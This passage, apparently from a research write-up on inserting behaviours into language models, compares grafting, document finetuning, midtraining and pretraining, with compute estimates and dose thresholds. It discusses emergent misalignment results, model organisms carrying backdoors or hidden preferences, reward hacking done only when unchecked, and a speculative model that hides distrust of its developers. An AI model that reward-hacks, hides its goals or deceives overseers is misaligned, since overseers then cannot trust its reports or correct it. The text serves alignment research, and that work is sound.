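An update learned from chat examples may have almost no effect at its normal strength. Nutter and colleagues tested this with emergent misalignment, using bad medical advice and risky financial advice. They trained Qwen3-14B's base checkpoint and the finished assistant on the same conversations in the same chat format, then asked eight harmless questions and sampled 100 answers to each.

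| Training data | Trained on the assistant, strength 1 | Graft, strength 1 | Graft, higher strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 15.0% misaligned | 0.13% | 15.8% at strength 3 |
| Risky financial advice | 17.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 12.2% at strength 2.5 |

The base checkpoint had learned from the examples. Its update was slightly larger than the assistant's, and training for three epochs instead of one still had no visible effect at strength 1. Nutter and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the weights used for training and those used for testing. The grafted model's answers were still mostly coherent at the higher strengths, whereas even a small increase in the strength of the assistant's own update made its answers less coherent.

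A larger multiplier doesn't work in every case, because it quickly broke the models trained on false facts. For Quillmere, an experimenter should test several strengths, since testing only strength 1 could make a successful update look like a failure. The experimenter should also compare models that express the preference equally and check the coherence of each one.

Increasing the strength of a grafted update can't replace training that depends on the inserted behaviour already being present. Suppose inserted documents teach a coding model to reward hack by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If developers then penalise this during reinforcement learning, the model might stop doing it or learn to do it only when nobody checks. Grafting the behaviour on after reinforcement learning skips that process. To study it, the experimenter has to add the update first and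 then run reinforcement learning on the grafted model.

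## What does it cost in compute and control?

Inserting documents before post-training takes much more compute than training a finished model on them, about twenty times as much for a small midtraining experiment and tens of thousands of times as much for a full pretraining run. The experimenter also gets fewer chances to correct a mistake, because each attempt takes longer and the result appears only at the end.

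### Estimating the compute

A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Computing the gradients takes about twice as much work, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with each other, which matters mainly for very long texts.

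Pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, like the largest in Hubble, takes an estimated 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10²² operations. Training a second model without the inserted content, for comparison, doubles this. SDF on a finished model of the same size, with 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each, takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 10¹⁸ operations. One pretraining run therefore takes as much computation as 25,000 SDF runs.

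Wei and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in 7,620 GPU-hours each, using NVIDIA A100s. Their 1-billion-parameter models took 1,130 GPU-hours for the same number of tokens. The larger models' figure works out at about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each GPU. At that speed, the main options compare as follows:

| Training run | Tokens | Operations | A100-hours |
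|---|---|---|---|
| SDF on a finished 8B model | 20 million | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| Midtraining Qwen3-14B on animal-welfare documents and replay | 27 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4 |
| Resuming OLMo 7B for 2,500 steps | 10.5 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 700 |
| Midtraining stage of Olmo 3 7B | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 6,700 |
| Hubble 8B, longer run | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 38,000 |
| Pretraining stage of Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 400,000 |

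Short runs rarely use GPUs this efficiently, so the first two would probably take longer in practice. On Hubble's cluster of 64 GPUs, the 500-billion-token run would take about 25 days, and its twin would take another 25.

The Hubble project used about 200,000 A100-hours. If the 500-billion-token runs took five times as long as the 100-billion-token ones, the models in the paper account for about 126,000 of those hours. The rest presumably went to trial runs, evaluations and earlier, slower set-ups, so an experimenter who budgets only for the final runs is likely to run out of compute.

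Resuming an open run takes much less compute. Chang and colleagues ran their 2,500 steps in about three days on eight A100s, or 576 GPU-hours. They give the same figure for models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, which seems slightly low for the larger one. Even so, a group with one server can study how a model learns a fact during real pretraining.

The number of operations understates the hardware needed to midtrain Nemotron Super. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, of which only 12 billion are active for each token (NVIDIA, 2026). Midtraining it on a billion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a sixth of what the resumed OLMo 7B run takes. But the run used 88 GH200s, a newer and larger GPU, because all 120 billion parameters have to fit in memory. Training with AdamW commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients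 and running averages. That comes to 1.9 terabytes, which would fill 24 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each before the model has processed any text.

Nutter and colleagues couldn't train more models at this scale, so their Nemotron comparison doesn't include the usual shortcut, SDF on the finished model. It therefore doesn't show how much better midtraining or grafting would be than that shortcut.

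### The cost of post-training

In a midtraining experiment, post-training can take more compute than the insertion. Nutter and colleagues midtrained Qwen3-14B on about 27 million tokens, then tuned it on 200,000 examples. If those examples were as long on average as the 200,000 conversations O'Brien and colleagues used, they totaled 258 million tokens and took about ten times as much compute as the midtraining. On that assumption, the two stages together took roughly twenty times as much compute as SDF on the same documents. The matched control also needs post-training, which doubles the total.

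The proportions reverse when the model has been pretrained from scratch. If they had the same average length, the 2.15 million conversations that Tice and colleagues used would add less than 1% to the compute needed to pretrain one of their models.

These figures cover only training on written examples. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate many answers, often long ones, and GPUs generate text less efficiently than they train on it. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that their 200,000 examples are only a fraction of what a production model receives. Testing whether an inserted value survives commercial post-training requires a much larger budget than these estimates suggest. Grafting avoids the repeated post-training, but it can't be used to test this.

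### Sharing a run between experiments

An experimenter can use less compute per result by putting several experiments into one training run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with ten. Training their 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. The control model, trained without the experiments, added only a tenth of that because they reused Ai2's open run for the first 90,000 steps.

Ten separate experiments, each with its own run and a control trained from scratch, would have taken about 18 times as much computation as running them together. A fairer comparison lets the ten runs share the one low-compute control, and they would then have taken about nine times as much. The preliminary check for interference added about 1% to the main run's compute. It used one 100-step test per experiment and one for the full combination, and each test took a thousandth of the main run's compute.

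Sharing a control saves compute even when the insertions need separate runs. Eleven of Hubble's 1-billion-parameter models were trained with insertions on 100 billion tokens and use the standard architecture. They differ in the timing, wording or selection of the inserted text, but one standard model serves as the control for all of them. Ten more controls would have taken another 11,300 GPU-hours. But if the shared control happens to be unusually good or bad at some task, the same error appears in all eleven comparisons.

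Sharing a run is also less suitable for some model organisms. A run that contains Quillmere, a backdoor and a hidden preference produces a single model with all three. An auditor can look for all three, but a researcher studying how the preference affects otherwise normal behaviour needs a model without the other two. If one set of documents is faulty, repeating that experiment requires another run, although the results of the others may still be usable. This happened to Wei and colleagues, who lost their ELLie dilution experiment but kept the others.

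### Finding and correcting mistakes

With SDF on a finished model, an experimenter who finds a contradiction in the Quillmere documents can fix it, train again and test the new model the same day. If the documents are spread through a pretraining run, the error has affected every later update by the time anyone notices. Correcting the remaining documents leaves a model trained on both versions. Unlearning the faulty version isn't dependable, since the methods tried on Hubble also damaged neighbouring knowledge. The clean solution is to restart from a checkpoint saved before the first faulty document, or from scratch if the documents were inserted from the first token.

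Testing checkpoints during the run catches some problems. The experimenter can measure the probability of "Dunholt" every few thousand steps and stop the run if it isn't rising. This works less well for behaviour, because post-training can weaken a trait or, as with Tice and colleagues' misaligned examples, reverse which of two models shows it more.

Early insertion also gives the experimenter less control over the strength of a behaviour. With SDF on a finished model, they can keep training until the behaviour is strong enough, and with a graft, they can adjust a multiplier without any training. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, the midtrained model showed the behaviour more weakly than the other models. To strengthen it, the experimenter would have to change the documents or the dose and then repeat both midtraining and post-training.

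It therefore makes sense to screen documents on a finished model or with a graft, and then midtrain only on the best set. However, screening is better at finding unclear wording and missing facts than at predicting what will survive post-training.

### Why the dose is hard to predict

Adding more synthetic content usually helps, but not always gradually. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found thresholds below which models learned almost nothing. They trained Pythia models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The wording and sentence order changed every time a biography appeared, and a model had to write a detail exactly to get credit.

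With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero as the biographies' share of the training data rose from 10% to 25%, and began to climb steadily only above a 30% share. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies remained near zero at a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. Increasing the model's size while keeping the share fixed had a similarly sudden effect. Thresholds also appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

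More training below the threshold hardly helped. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long at r = 0.2, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. At higher ratios, halving r roughly doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy. Below about 0.4, the number rose much faster as r fell. At r = 0.25, it was more than twice the number extrapolated from an exponential fit to the higher ratios.

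Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it lowers the loss most. In simplified form, suppose a model with capacity M has a loss of A·M^(−α) on web text, plus a constant. One more unit of capacity spent on web text lowers the average loss by about (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1). Spent on biographies, it lowers the average loss by r·b, where b is the reduction in loss on the biographies themselves. Learning the biographies is worthwhile only if

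r·b > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1)

The right-hand side shrinks as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. When r is small, the threshold is roughly proportional to M^(−α−1). If α were 0.3, a model with ten times the capacity would have a threshold about 20 times lower. Gu and colleagues found that the predicted power law held for both invented biographies and real facts from Wikipedia.

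The value of b depends on how often each fact appears. Dividing the same number of tokens among more biographies makes each one less worthwhile to learn. Gu and colleagues had more success when they randomly dropped some of the biographies or added shorter versions of them, because the remaining facts then appeared more often.

These ratios are far higher than the 0.02% that Quillmere would make up in Olmo 3's midtraining data, but the spacing between appearances is a better comparison:

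| Inserted item | Model size | Tokens between appearances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, biography at r = 0.2 | 70 million | 160 million | Almost nothing learned |
| Gu and colleagues, biography at r = 0.2 | 410 million | 640 million | Almost nothing learned |
| Hubble, biography with 256 copies | 8 billion | 2 billion | Right email address chosen for 86% |
| Quillmere's founding date in midtraining | 7 billion | 5 million | Not tested |

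The tests differ because the Hubble model only had to choose an address from a list, and its biographies repeated the same wording. But Hubble's larger model clearly learned at a much lower frequency than the one at which Gu and colleagues' small models failed. Quillmere's founding date would appear at a higher frequency than either, so it would probably be above the threshold, while a detail that only one of the 40,000 documents mentions would probably be below it.

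A pilot with a small model can therefore make an adequate dose look useless. A short pilot can make an inadequate dose look useful, because dilution in the full run weakens what the model remembers. The safest pilot uses the full-sized model from a checkpoint of the real run, but it also uses the most compute.

Adjusting the dose during training avoids some of the guesswork. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried this with their invented facts, and the likelihood score ended at 0.05, short of the 0.08 target. The method needs a test that works on a base model, so it is easier to use for facts than for an assistant's conduct.

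Thresholds may also apply to skills. Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics corpus with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models trained on a mix of this corpus and web text showed similar sudden improvements. An inserted behaviour could have a threshold too. A failed insertion would then be hard to interpret, because a slightly higher dose might have worked.

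### Learning the wrong lesson

Inserting enough synthetic content doesn't guarantee that a model learns what the experimenter intended. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form with the correct answers, then tested the models on the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form. The models did worse on these than on questions they had never seen, and for the larger model, more copies lowered accuracy further. The models had evidently learned something tied to the original format that didn't help in the new one.

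It can be hard to tell whether a model organism has learned the wrong lesson or produced an interesting result. Nutter and colleagues give the example of a model trained to lie about one subject that then lies about others. This might show that dishonesty spreads, but some of the apparent lies might instead be a symptom of reality drift. Midtraining makes this confusion less likely, though the experimenter still has to measure the drift.

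### Could documents about good AIs backfire?

Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment as well as capabilities when choosing pretraining data. A speculative objection is that this could work in current models but fail in more capable ones.

A language model may be able to recognise text written by another language model, and invented reports about admirable AIs are also unusual because nothing else in the corpus refers to them. A sufficiently capable assistant could infer that its developers fabricated part of its picture of the world because they didn't trust it. Its training data also contains stories about people who discover that their world is a deception and rebel against its creators. If the assistant came to resemble such a character, the documents would have made it distrust its developers and perhaps hide that distrust.

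One reply is that nobody has observed this. It is also unclear why a model would resent good examples in pretraining more than it would resent correction in post-training. The counterargument is that pretraining effects can persist through later training, so a suspicious character formed in pretraining might be harder to remove, even if it were no more likely to form.

A second reply is that during pretraining the model has no settled identity and probably doesn't recognise that a document is meant to shape it. To object later, it would have to remember the documents in some detail and distinguish them from all the other synthetic text in its training data, such as generated mathematics problems. But a model might represent fabricated and real documents differently without recalling any particular one, and the finished assistant could draw on that difference. Also, unlike mathematics problems,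 documents about what AIs do and what developers want make claims about the world.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the source a document credited made little difference to the models, but the models represented some of the most implausible claims differently from true ones. These experiments also used only about 20 million synthetic tokens per claim, compared with 5.5 billion in Tice and colleagues' longest condition.

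Developers could avoid the deception by labelling the documents as stories written for training, which people on both sides of this argument support. It isn't yet known whether labelled documents would work as well, but developers could test this with little compute by midtraining one model on labelled documents and another on unlabelled ones. They could also use more real writing about cooperative AIs, although there may not be enough of it. The objection applies less to the first-person reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, because they comment on existing documents and don't report invented events.

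The objection is a reason to test larger models for mistrust of their developers, but so far it is a weak reason to avoid alignment documents. It hardly applies to Quillmere, because false information about a lens company doesn't reveal why developers trained a model as they did.

### Who can run these experiments?

OLMo is still the most practical choice for outsiders who want to resume pretraining. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released a Python package for running such experiments on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Outsiders can also midtrain a model such as Qwen3-14B, which has a base checkpoint but no public post-training recipe, though the resulting assistant will be less realistic.

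NVIDIA has released Nemotron 3 Super's base and post-trained checkpoints along with datasets, so outsiders can midtrain the model if they can get enough GPUs. Few could afford to pretrain twins of it, because pretraining it on 25 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate above, 75 times as many as Hubble's largest run. K2 Horizon's largest model has 375 billion parameters and would need about 6 terabytes of memory for full training with AdamW, roughly three times as much as Nemotron.

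At this scale, most outside researchers are limited to adapters and grafts, methods whose resemblance to early insertion is in question. They can't apply even those to the base checkpoints of closed commercial models. The developers have the checkpoints, data and post-training pipelines, but they have reasons not to make twins of their largest models. An untouched twin would double the cost of the most expensive stage, and a company wouldn't want a deliberately inserted fault in a model it plans to release. A separate midtraining branch avoids both problems, and OpenAI used one for its published experiment, on a model about the size of o4-mini.
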